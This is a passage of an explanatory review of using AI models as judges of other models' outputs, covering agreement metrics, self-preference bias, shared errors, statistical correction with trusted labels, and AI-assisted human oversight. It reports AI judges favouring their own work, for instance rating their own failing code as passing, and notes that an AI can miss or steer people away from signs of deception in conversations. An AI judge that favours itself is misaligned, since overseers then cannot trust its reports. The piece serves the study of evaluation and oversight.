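Zheng and colleagues justified using GPT-4 as a judge by comparing it with people on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions. The 58 human judges were mostly graduate students. GPT-4 agreed with a person 85% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. These figures leave out ties and verdicts that changed with the order of the answers, which made up about a third of the comparisons between GPT-4 and people. With those included, the figures were 66% and 63%.

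An AI judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other without being more accurate than they are. Suppose each person independently picks the more popular of two answers with probability p. Two people then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 81% when p is about 89%. A judge that always picked the popular answer would agree with a person about 89% of the time, because only the person would have random lapses.

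It would also repeat every error that most people make. Suppose that raters share a bias that makes the worse answer more popular in 30% of comparisons, and that each rater picks the popular answer 90% of the time:

| Judge | Agreement with a rater | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the popular answer | 90% | 70% |
| Another rater | 82% | 66% |
| Always picks the better answer | 66% | 100% |

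Choosing a judge by its agreement with raters has the same flaw as checking reward models on held-out ratings, because the perfect judge would rank last. Replacing raters with a judge chosen this way removes some of their random error but keeps their shared bias. Many judges have also already learned from raters through RLHF, which Zheng and colleagues give as a reason to expect models such as GPT-4 to match human preferences.

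### The alternative annotator test

A figure such as 85% doesn't show whether a judge is good enough to replace a person. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a statistical test to decide this. It needs at least three human annotators and usually 50 to 100 items that they have all judged.

The test sets aside one rater at a time and checks who matches the remaining raters better, that rater or the model. For a choice between categories, each gets a score on every item equal to the share of remaining raters who gave the same answer. ρ(model) is the share of items on which the model scores at least as high as the rater who was set aside, and ρ(rater) is the share on which that rater scores at least as high as the model. The model beats the rater if a significance test supports

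ρ(model) > ρ(rater) − ε

The model passes if it beats at least half the raters, after a correction for running several tests at once. The allowance ε reflects the model's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts, whose time costs more. A model can therefore fall further short of an expert than of a crowdworker and still be accepted as a replacement.

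The study tested six models on ten datasets, including restaurant reviews, climate articles and pictures of skin lesions. With a simple prompt, at least one model passed on eight of them. Adding four worked examples to the prompt let two models pass on a ninth, SummEval, a collection of rated news summaries. Results could also vary within a dataset. On the skin lesions, every model tested passed when judging colour but struggled with shape.

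No model passed on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 had earlier agreed with people 85% of the time. The best, GPT-4o, matched the majority verdict 68% of the time and beat none of the three experts. The two results don't contradict each other, because this dataset had only 120 comparisons and counted ties as a third possible answer. But they show how much the case for using a model as a judge can depend on how researchers measure agreement.

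Calderon and colleagues assume that correct labels are unavailable and use the raters' collective answers as an approximation. They prove that the best possible judge under their test gives the majority vote on every item, or the average when raters give numerical scores. In the example with the 30% shared bias and three raters, a judge that always picks the better answer has a ρ(model) of 78% against a ρ(rater) of 94%. It fails because the 16-point gap exceeds the allowance for crowdworkers. A judge that always picks the popular answer passes easily, with a ρ(model) of nearly 100% against a ρ(rater) of 92%.

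The researchers warn that someone could make a poor model pass the test by comparing it with weak raters, so they ask for details of who the raters were and how well they agreed with each other. Reporting agreement exposes careless raters, but not raters who agree because they make the same mistake.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) is a later version of the test that doesn't need the same people to judge every item. It replaces one human judgement per item with the model's, and the model passes if disagreement within the panel rises by no more than a set limit, 10% by default. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, models passed in 35% of the combinations tested, or 47% when each used its best prompt. Omar and colleagues say the aim is to preserve the signal that raters share. That signal includes any shared bias, so a model that corrected the bias could fail for doing so.

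### Do judges favour their own answers?

Model judges can also add errors. The best known is self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's answers had a win rate 10% higher when GPT-4 was the judge than when people were. For Claude v1 the difference was 25%, but GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Zheng and colleagues thought the data too limited to establish whether the models were biased towards their own answers.

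Self-preference is hard to measure because a strong model may pick its own answers because they are better. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to rule this out by comparing only answers of equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 questions, and two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored the answers out of ten. Answers within a quarter of a point counted as equal. The researchers measured how often a judge chose its own answer regardless of which answer was shown first, then subtracted how often it chose a given answer in pairs written by other models.

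Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three showed no clear bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat had the largest bias in its own favour, choosing its own answer 74% of the time compared with a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest bias against itself, choosing its own answer 19% of the time compared with a baseline of 42%. The quality of a model's answers was not clearly related to its bias. Of the thirteen models that reliably recognised a much better answer, six favoured their own answers by more than the researchers' threshold. Yang and colleagues conclude that a stronger model is not necessarily a fairer judge.

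That conclusion seems right, but it is less clear whether the bias concerns authorship. Yang and colleagues say the subtraction removes general tastes, such as a liking for long answers. But their definition counts each pair of outside answers from both sides, so the baseline averages half the share of pairs on which the judge gives a consistent verdict. It therefore corrects for indecision but not for tastes in style. A judge that likes bullet points and writes a lot of them would appear to favour itself, even if it would like the same answer just as much from another model. The average bias over all twenty models is under 2 points, as one might expect if some models like their own style and others don't.

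*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) examines a different source of error in measuring self-preference. Earlier studies looked at questions where the judge's own answer was worse than another model's, and counted each vote for the judge's answer as self-preference. But the judge often finds these questions hard, and a judge that guessed at random would vote for its own worse answer half the time and so would seem strongly biased.

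Their control replaces the judge's answer with one from a third model that also lost to the same opponent. The judge compares this substitute with the opponent, and the difference is the measured self-preference:

self-preference = P(vote for own losing answer) − P(vote for another model's losing answer)

For the judge that guesses, both probabilities are 50% and the difference is zero. The control changed the results of earlier experiments considerably:

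| Judge and task | Votes for its own losing answer | Excess over the control |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 32.9% | −4.7 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B, mathematics | 54.1% | 20.0 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, general knowledge | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the self-preference in the original figures exceeded the control, and about half of the individual results lost statistical significance. A judge might also prefer its own wrong answer because it would rate that answer correct whoever wrote it. The researchers tested this by using only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, and got similar but less precise results.

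Some of the remaining effects are large, although the 20-point effect for Qwen2.5 72B is based on only 20 questions. The effects also tend to increase with model size. On a test of general instruction following, the excess grew from about zero for the smallest Qwen2.5 models to 12 points for the 32-billion-parameter model. So the control removes most of the apparent self-preference, but what remains supports the claim that stronger models are not fairer judges of their own work. Roytburg and colleagues mostly tested models from 2024 or earlier, and on the open-ended tasks they relied on other model judges to decide which answer was worse.

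Newer models still favour their own answers when judging. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had AI judges decide whether answers met specific criteria that a program could also check. On coding problems, GPT-5's verdicts were right 97% of the time. But when a program failed a test, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to wrongly mark it as passing if GPT-5 had written the program as it was if an unrelated model had. One possible reason is that a model judging its own code may miss the same bugs it missed while writing it.

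Pombal and colleagues also used HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by people, and found that self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points, which could easily change a ranking. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), another medical study, eight recent models ranked one another's answers. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 positions on average.

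### Mistakes that models share

An obvious precaution is to choose a judge from a different company. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, show why this may not be enough. They measure how similar two models are by how often they give the same answer to multiple-choice questions, beyond what their accuracy would lead one to expect:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

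Expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would give the same answer. Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. If they were independent, they would both be right on 64% of questions and choose the same wrong option on about 1.3%, so expected agreement is about 65%. If they actually agree on 79%, κ is about 0.39. A κ of zero would mean that their mistakes overlap only by chance. The full measure also accounts for the models' confidence by using the probabilities they assign to each option.

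Nine judges then marked 39 models' written answers to difficult exam questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. Multiple-choice versions of the questions gave the models' real accuracy. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Models similar to a judge may also be more accurate, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5 72B, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's. The real accuracies were 41% and 51%, so the judge ranked the two models in the wrong order and greatly overestimated both.

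Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. The evidence is correlational, and the models date from early 2025 or before. If the trend has continued, the errors the best models still make are the ones other strong models are most likely to miss. Shared errors would also limit how much a panel of judges can help, just as averaging the ratings of a thousand people doesn't remove a bias they share. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five judges from different families reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate it.

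Shared tastes also make it harder to tell whether models that answer well judge well. Liu and colleagues, who proposed ranking models by their performance as judges, found a strong correlation between the two abilities across models, but they used a single strong model as the reference for both. A model with similar tastes to the reference would write answers the reference liked and give verdicts it agreed with, so some of the correlation may reflect this resemblance. The ranking's match with human preferences is good evidence that it can predict which models people will like, but weaker evidence that it can identify a judge that can detect what people miss. A correlation across models also doesn't guarantee good judgement on a particular question. GPT-4, for example, misjudged answers to mathematics problems it could solve.

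### Whether cheap judgement is good enough

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers adopted model judges too early. It questions four common assumptions: that models can stand in for human judgement, that they are capable evaluators, that they make evaluation scalable, and that they save money once one counts their wider social and environmental costs. The first matters most here because researchers usually validate a judge by its correlation with human ratings, which is convincing only if those ratings are valid.

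SummEval's raters saw five summaries together and scored the fluency of each from 1 to 5, with fluency defined as well-written, grammatical sentences. Chehbouni and colleagues looked at three studies that used these ratings to validate model judges. One included the original definition but labelled the bottom of the scale "disfluency", which usually refers to a problem with speech. Another wrote its own definition, and the third gave none. The scales also varied, with some running from 1 to 3 and others up to 100. Even if a judge's scores correlate well with the human ratings under all these conditions, it is hard to tell what quality both reflect. It may not be fluency, since models often confuse fluency with other qualities such as relevance.

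Omar and colleagues argue that a small loss of agreement is often worth it because model judgements are so much cheaper. Yang and colleagues paid $77.81 for two models to score 2,000 answers, and estimate that having three people score each answer would have cost $5,000 to $7,500. At the models' price, a developer can test every new version of a system, which few could afford to do with people.

AI judges can be very consistent. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), two small models gave exactly the same score when they repeated a judgement 97.3% and 92.3% of the time. This doesn't make the scores right, but a consistent error is easier to correct than an erratic one once its size is known.

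A judge's error is hard to measure because a developer needs some answers whose quality is known from a better source than the judge. The developer can then use those answers to correct the judge's scores. The same correction may not work for every system, because the error can depend on which one wrote the answer. On HealthBench, GPT-5 scored itself about 4 points higher than a panel of judges did, so subtracting 4 points from every model's score would leave GPT-5's advantage intact. The error can also change when the company behind the judge updates it, so Yang and colleagues recommend remeasuring a judge's bias regularly.

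## Correcting scores with a small set of trusted labels

Developers correct a cheap judge's scores with trusted labels, which are careful judgements of a small sample of the answers. The statistics are the same whether the judge is an AI model or a hurried crowdworker.

### Working back from a judge's error rates

Suppose a judge accepts 72% of a system's answers. Trusted labels show that it accepts 90% of right answers (its true positive rate) and 40% of wrong ones (its false positive rate). Its acceptances are a mixture of the two:

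observed rate = true rate × true positive rate + (1 − true rate) × false positive rate

Rearranging this gives

true rate = (observed rate − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

which is (0.72 − 0.40) / (0.90 − 0.40) = 0.64. So 64% of the answers are right, and the judge's figure was 8 points too high. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, trace this correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen.

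The formula can be very imprecise. If the trusted labels cover 100 answers, 64 right and 36 wrong, the standard errors of the judge's two rates are about 4 and 8 points. The corrected figure then has a standard error of 7.6 points, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge. A developer who ignored the judge and counted the right answers among those 100 would get a standard error of 4.8 points. The formula does worse because it uses the trusted labels only to estimate the judge's two rates, and ignores the direct evidence they provide about the system's accuracy.

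### Prediction-powered inference

A method that uses both kinds of information is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. It needs no assumptions about how the judge works:

estimate = judge's average on many answers + average of (trusted label − judge's verdict) on a few

Suppose the judge accepts 72% of 10,000 answers. On a separate random sample of 100, it accepts 70 and the trusted raters accept 62. The judge's rate on the sample is 8 points higher than the raters', so the corrected estimate is 72 − 8 = 64%. The trusted labels alone would have given 62%. The judge's scores help because it accepted a slightly smaller share of the sample than of the 10,000 answers, which suggests that the sample happened to be a little worse than average.

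If the judge is poor, its verdicts can add more noise than they remove. Later versions of the method therefore multiply them by a weight λ, which the developer estimates from the data. With λ = 0 the judge has no influence, and with λ = 1 the formula is the one above. For the judge with rates of 90% and 40%, 100 trusted labels and unlimited verdicts give these results:

| Method | Standard error |
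|---|---|
| Error-rate correction | 7.6 points |
| Trusted labels alone | 4.8 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | 4.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, best λ (0.57) | 4.1 points |

When there are many judge verdicts and they are given the best weight, they reduce the number of trusted labels needed for a given precision by a fraction equal to the squared correlation between the verdicts and the trusted labels. Here that fraction is 0.29, so 71 trusted labels combined with the judge's verdicts give as precise an estimate as 100 trusted labels alone.

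Gao, Sicilia and Shi tested the method on machine translation, estimating how much higher people would score one system than another. When they used only an AI judge, GEMBA, the 95% confidence intervals contained the right difference only about 30% of the time. After correction, the figure was close to 95%, and the intervals were still narrower than those from human scores alone. They also found that the usual significance test can give too many false positives when there are few trusted labels, and they offer a permutation test for such cases.

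Because a judge's error varies between systems, each system's score needs its own correction. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that an uncorrected judge can reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge answers 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, and its answers serve as the answer key. Two newer models correctly answer every question the judge got right and some that it got wrong, for totals of 85% and 90%. The 85% model matches the judge on 95% of questions, because it repeats the judge's mistake on 15%. The 90% model repeats the mistake on only 10%, so it matches the judge on 90% and ranks below the weaker model.

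A judge whose verdicts are right 85% of the time can still score one model up to 15 points too high and another up to 15 points too low. Without further assumptions, it can reliably rank only models that are more than 30 points apart.

### Certifying a system, and limiting the judge's error rates

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) adapts the error-rate correction for developers who need to know only whether a system's failure rate is below some limit. Suppose the limit is 25%, and the judge flags 90% of failures and 10% of good answers. A system exactly at the limit would have 0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 10% = 30% of its answers flagged. The test subtracts a safety margin from this figure, and the margin is larger when there are fewer trusted labels. With 100 trusted labels, 10,000 verdicts and a 5% risk of passing a system at the limit, the margin is about 5 points. The system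 therefore passes if the judge flags fewer than 25% of its answers, which corresponds to a true failure rate of about 19%. With the 100 trusted labels alone, the cut-off would be about 18%, so adding even this fairly good judge makes the test only slightly less strict.

Feng and colleagues prove that the risk of certifying an unsafe system stays at the chosen level, apart from an approximation error that shrinks as the samples grow. They warn that the approximation may be poor when failures are rare or there are very few trusted labels. In experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe answers, the risk stayed near 5%. When the judge was good, their test passed more safe systems than a test using trusted labels alone, but prediction-powered inference usually passed even more. The advantage of their test is that it shows the developer whether the judge tends to miss failures or raise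 false alarms. A test given the judge's exact error rates would have more power than all the practical methods, so having to estimate those rates accounts for much of the lost power.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the system's failure rate and the judge's two error rates together, choosing the values that make all the labels most probable. It also restricts the judge's rates to a plausible range, which stops the estimate from drifting to implausible values when trusted labels are scarce. For example, if the judge flagged 22 of 25 known failures, the default range for the share of failures it catches would be roughly 77% to 93%.

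The restriction lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with prediction-powered inference and similar methods, roughly the same gain as adding 10% more trusted labels. A version that estimated the judge's error rates separately for its more and less confident verdicts lowered it by up to about 30%. The restriction can also introduce bias. Shen and colleagues prove that if a developer fixes the judge's rates at slightly wrong values, collecting more data does not remove the resulting error. For a system that fails 5% of the time, a mistake about how often the judge flags good answers causes 19 times as much error as an equal mistake about how often it catches failures. The proofs cover only fixed values, but the experiments used ranges, so the case for ranges is mainly empirical.

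Developers can also choose more carefully which answers to label. In *Metric Match*, Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026) draw several random samples of answers and pick one on which the judge agrees with other AI models about as much as it does on the full set. With this method, they needed about a third fewer labels to measure how well a judge's scores track people's.

### Why a weaker judge saves at most half the labels

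Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than half if a judge's verdicts are wrong at least as often as the answers it judges. They assume that the developer labels a random sample and that each answer is simply right or wrong.

To see why, take a system that gives 90 right answers out of 100, and judges that are each wrong about 10 of the 100:

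| Judge's verdicts | Squared correlation with trusted labels | What 100 trusted labels are worth with the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Flags all 10 wrong answers and 10 right ones | 0.44 | 180 labels |
| Flags 5 wrong answers and 5 right ones | 0.20 | 125 labels |
| Accepts everything | 0 | 100 labels |

Even the most useful of these judges flags one correct answer for every wrong answer the system gives. A flagged answer is therefore equally likely to be right or wrong, and more than half of the original uncertainty remains. The squared correlation stays below 0.5 but approaches it as the system gets better, so the judge multiplies the effective number of labels by at most 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2. All three judges are right 90% of the time, so a high agreement rate does not guarantee that a judge will reduce the number of trusted labels needed.

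In tests on MT-Bench and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the gain stayed below a factor of two, and was often much smaller, except when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no increased the gain a little. It then slightly exceeded a factor of two when Llama 3.1 405B judged a model 5% less accurate than itself.

The limit rises when judging is easier than answering. If the judge makes a tenth as many mistakes as the system, the limit is a factor of 20. The proof also doesn't cover methods that accept some bias, like that of Shen and colleagues, though their reported gains over prediction-powered inference are modest.

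Dorner and colleagues point out that the same limit applies to crowdworkers. Once a system makes fewer mistakes than the crowdworkers checking it, even millions of their ratings help no more than doubling the number of trusted labels would. Developers therefore need trusted labels most for the newest systems, which are also the hardest to judge.

### What a perfect correction returns

All these methods treat the trusted labels as the truth. An "unbiased" estimate is one that is right on average about what the trusted raters would say. Suppose half of a system's answers are right, and the trusted raters accept 90% of the right ones and 45% of the wrong ones. They would accept

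0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 45% = 67.5%

of all answers. A perfect correction of the cheap judge therefore returns 67.5%, the trusted raters' approval rate, and not 50%. Collecting more trusted labels only narrows the interval around 67.5%.

If further training only made the wrong answers more convincing, as in Wen and colleagues' experiments, and the trusted raters then accepted 65% of them, the corrected score would rise by 10 points to 77.5%.

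Applying the error-rate formula to the trusted raters as well would give the right result: (0.675 − 0.45) / (0.90 − 0.45) = 0.50. But this requires the trusted raters' error rates, which we can measure only with an answer key.

The meaning of a corrected score depends on where the trusted labels come from. MMLU has an answer key, so its corrected score estimates accuracy. Feng and colleagues base their certificates on human labels of toxic or unsafe text, and they caution that any biases in those labels carry over into the certificates.

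Correction is still worthwhile if the trusted raters are better than the cheap judge. A developer who can't afford to have experts spend an hour on each of 10,000 answers may be able to afford it for 200. Using those 200 labels to correct the cheap judge's scores removes errors that come from haste or lack of knowledge, but leaves any that the experts share.

### Is a liking for length a bias?

Some developers try to remove a suspected bias directly from the comparisons, without trusted labels. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) examines the usual method, which adds a term for a trait such as length to the Bradley-Terry model, much as Arena's style adjustment does. The software estimates the quality q of each answer together with c, the judge's preference for the trait, and κ, its preference for whichever answer comes first. It then ranks the answers by q.

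Xu and colleagues prove that comparisons cannot separate q from c. If one adds any number δ to the quality of every answer with the trait and subtracts δ from c, all the predicted probabilities stay the same. Suppose a judge prefers a long answer to a short one 67% of the time. If κ is zero, this means that the long answer's quality plus c exceeds the short answer's quality by 0.7. Each of these explanations fits equally well:

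| Quality of long answer | Quality of short answer | Judge's liking for length (c) | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.8 | 0 | Long |
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Long |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 | Short |

Ferrara and colleagues had proved a similar result for training. Xu and colleagues also trace the "debiased" score to the software's built-in assumption that quality and the trait are unrelated. This assumption determines which of the possible explanations the software uses. The software then attributes most of the association between length and winning to bias, whether or not longer answers are better.

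They confirmed this by fixing c at different values, re-estimating all the qualities, and checking whether the model fitted worse. The fit did not change in any of the 48 sets of comparisons, and using 26 times as many comparisons made no difference. The κ term doesn't have this problem, because a developer can show the same two answers in both orders.

Arena's style adjustment produces a definite estimate because it gives each chatbot a single strength across many answers of different lengths. But it has to assume that a chatbot's longer answers are no better than its shorter ones, which votes alone can't confirm.

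The effect of correcting for length varies. LLMBar contains pairs of answers in which the worse one was designed to look attractive. In one group of these pairs, GPT-4o-mini preferred the longer answer 40% of the time, while people did so only 13% of the time. Correcting for length and formatting raised its agreement with people from 58% to 86%. That correction used the human labels to learn how much to remove, so the result doesn't show what is possible without trusted labels.

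A correction made without trusted labels reduced the share of best summaries identified on SummEval's news summaries from 0.52 to 0.43. On Nectar, a collection of ranked chatbot answers, the share of best answers identified fell from 0.58 to 0.52. Xu and colleagues conclude that length was a legitimate sign of quality in both datasets. That may be true of the summaries, but the reference there was human scores, and the raters may themselves have been biased towards length. Nectar's reference was a ranking by GPT-4, which rewards detail. Removing a bias can look harmful when the reference shares it, as with held-out ratings.

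One solution is to write a short and a long version of the same content. Both versions have the same quality, so a judge's preference between them reflects only the extra words. Comparing 40 such pairs gave a clear estimate of c. This works for padding that adds no information, but it can't show whether a longer answer that explains more is better, because the content differs too.

The other solution is to use the correction only if the corrected scores agree with the trusted labels at least as well as the uncorrected scores do. In Xu and colleagues' tests, harmful corrections never passed this check when it used 10 or more labels, but many useful ones failed it too. With 40 labels, a useful correction passed only 59% of the time. The result also depends on the trusted raters' own tastes. If the raters prefer longer responses, a correction for length would fail the check.

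### When debiasing turns differences into ties

A simpler way to debias an AI judge is to tell it what to ignore. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) tested this with citations. On one set of questions, GPT-5.5 preferred an answer with added source labels and similar decoration to one with the same content 86% of the time. Stricter instructions to ignore citations removed the preference.

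The instructions also made judges overlook real differences. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of answers, both reaching the right conclusion. In each pair, the plain answer gave all the supporting steps, while the one with citations left out or weakened a step. Two people independently preferred the plain answer in 91 pairs. When told to put correctness first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the plain answer 71.5% of the time and DeepSeek V4-Flash 79%, and both called almost all the other pairs ties. Under the strictest instructions, those two judges chose it 11–15% of the time and GPT-5.5 2%.

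The strictest instruction was a stress test that pushed judges towards ties, so its figures exaggerate the effect of a sensible prompt. But the milder instruction resembles ones that developers use. The usual checks would not reveal the problem, because the judges still recognised clearly wrong answers at least 93% of the time and correctly called a tie when two answers had the same content.

Ties can hide a real improvement. If a developer counts a tie as half a win, the better answers have a win rate of about 51% under GPT-5.5's strictest verdicts, which looks like no difference. Prediction-powered inference could correct the average, but a judge that nearly always calls a tie barely reduces the number of trusted labels needed, because its verdicts have almost no correlation with those labels.

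Zhao and colleagues recovered most of the lost differences in two steps. An AI model first rewrites each answer as a plain record of its conclusion, its supporting steps and anything missing, and the judge then compares the records. The three commercial judges chose the better answer in at least 97% of cases, at five to six times the price of a single verdict. Part of this success may come from the rewriting step, which already notes the missing support that the judge is supposed to find.

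## Giving raters help from AI

A corrected score cannot be better than the trusted raters' judgement, so some researchers try to improve that judgement. Amplified oversight, also called scalable oversight, means using AI to help people judge AI outputs that they could not judge well alone. The AI may supply evidence, criticise an answer or argue with another AI in front of the rater. Developers can also divide the rating between people and an AI judge, giving people only the answers that the AI judge is likely to get wrong.

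### Sending the AI's unsure cases to people

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested both approaches on fact-checking at Google DeepMind. The test used 1,918 sentences from answers Gemini had given to real users. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and their majority label served as the answer key.

The researchers trained an AI model to split a sentence into claims, search the web, select quotations, reason about each claim and give a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, dropped the badly formatted runs and took the majority verdict. They used the share of runs that agreed with the majority as the model's confidence. This confidence was fairly well calibrated, meaning it roughly matched how often the verdicts were right.

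The AI matched the answer key 87.7% of the time. Individual crowdworkers matched it 75.1% of the time, and their majority vote matched it 80.6% of the time (an appendix gives 84.7%, still below the AI). But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, while the crowdworkers' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Letting the crowdworkers decide those sentences gave about 30 more correct labels and raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%.

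In another experiment, raters also saw the AI's search results and selected quotations, but not its reasoning or verdict. Their majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, and overall accuracy reached 91.3%. Both totals may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they tested it on.

### Why a verdict misled raters

Jain and colleagues had chosen this form of help after comparing nine alternatives, with about 70 crowdworkers in each group. Three of the groups show the pattern on the 280 uncertain sentences:

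| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71% | 62% | 67% |
| Search results and quotations | 79% | 64% | 73% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 70% |

(The 45% can be calculated from the other figures in its row.) Raters who saw the verdict often adopted it, so they did better than unaided raters when it was right and worse when it was wrong. A developer who looked only at the overall column would see a small improvement and miss the second effect, which is called over-reliance.

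Checking a claim takes effort, which raters can avoid by accepting the AI's verdict. Raters who saw only a verdict and a confidence score also did significantly worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong, even though its confidence was low on all these sentences. A bonus that doubled the pay of raters who reached 80% accuracy did not help much, and raters still relied too heavily on the AI. Raters who saw only quotations had to reach their own conclusions, and a quotation can be useful even if the AI misread it.

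The evidence that quotations help is modest. The improvement had a p-value of 0.023, but nine independent comparisons would produce at least one result that strong by chance about a fifth of the time.

The benefit also disappeared with practice. In a later round with the same pool of raters, unaided accuracy on the 280 sentences had risen from 67% to 74%. Quotations no longer made a measurable difference, and the full report with verdict and confidence lowered accuracy to 70%. Practised raters could probably find the evidence themselves, so the AI helped them less but could still mislead them.

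This makes the 91.3% harder to interpret. The experiment that produced it was open to people who had taken part before, whereas the 89.3% came from the first round. In the last round, sending uncertain sentences to practised raters gave 90.3% without help and 90.5% with quotations. Practice may therefore account for much of the two-point gain, as Jain and colleagues partly acknowledge.

### A gain of about four answers

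Jain also led a broader study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026). It used 1,886 items from nine sources, including long stories, expert science questions and conversations in which an AI might be deceiving someone. The researchers left out one source that the AI, GPT-5-mini, found too easy, and used some of the remaining items to set the cut-offs. On the other 952, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and the human raters' majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. The best way of dividing the items between the AI and the raters was right 69.3% of the time.

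That gain of 0.4 points amounts to about four answers. The researchers estimate that a study of this size had a 5.4% chance of detecting such a small effect, so the result is compatible with no gain.

Dividing the work helps only if people correctly answer some of the questions the AI gets wrong and the developer can tell which ones. The second condition failed because GPT-5-mini's confidence was similar on right and wrong answers. On the deception tasks, its confidence distinguished between them no better than chance. Xu and colleagues had also tried measuring agreement between repeated answers, as in the fact-checking study, but this predicted accuracy less well than asking the model how confident it was.

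The first condition held only weakly. The AI was wrong and people's majority vote was right on just 8.9% of items, so even a perfect division of the work would have got only about 78% of items right. The majority vote corrected fewer than three in ten of the AI's mistakes, whereas unaided individuals in the fact-checking study were right on 62% of the AI's mistakes among the 280 uncertain sentences. Some of this difference comes from the format, because a rater guessing between two labels will correct about half of the AI's mistakes, while a guess at an open question is almost never right. Results from fact-checking single sentences may therefore overstate how much people can add in most work.

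Xu and colleagues also tried two kinds of help on the items where the AI was least confident. Showing people the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right, but by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. The researchers call this over-reliance, but it is milder than in the fact-checking study because people did not get worse. People tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct.

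The other method had the AI split each question into smaller ones and pass the uncertain parts to people. This seemed to help with long stories but not with detecting deception. Given a conversation about gardening, the AI produced questions about gardening and none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. Such questions direct people's attention away from signs of deception that the AI missed, so people can't correct the error.

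### Reviewing an answer that is already there

People might resist a wrong verdict if they had more time. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-option questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants saw GPT-4's answer, knew that such answers were usually but not always right, and then researched each question online for about 20 minutes.

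Participants in the main study were right 74% of the time with help from AI. GPT-4 alone was right 75% of the time, and a separate group of ten people who did the same research without AI managed 73%. Nobody in the main study did as well as the best two of those ten. Doing research also made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer when it was wrong, even in a group that earned $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suspect that participants trusted the conclusion more whenever they found support for any of the claims around it. A list of AI-written research questions did not help, and the quality of the questions may be why, since experts thought fewer than half were likely to be useful.

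Many companies use a similar arrangement to check model judges. The judge scores an answer, and a person reviews the score and corrects it if necessary. Laura Dietz, a computer scientist at the University of New Hampshire, argues in *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* that reviewers often approve the score with little scrutiny. Their opinion starts from the judge's score and stays too close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. If developers then use the corrections to improve the judge, they train it on labels its own scores have influenced.

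People who score answers before seeing the machine's score can't anchor on it. But Dietz points out that a long answer is hard to reduce to one number, and that people change their criteria as they go. She proposes that experts list the facts a good answer to each request must contain, and that an AI then check which of them appear in each answer. For a question about a medicine, the list might include the dose and a dangerous interaction.

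This puts the expert's judgement before the AI's and leaves less to read. An answer should also be less likely to gain marks for sounding confident. But the method still depends on the experts' list. If they all overlook the interaction, an answer that omits it gets full marks, and a false claim about something not on the list may go unnoticed. Dietz reports no comparison of the method's accuracy with that of the alternatives.

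### Critique

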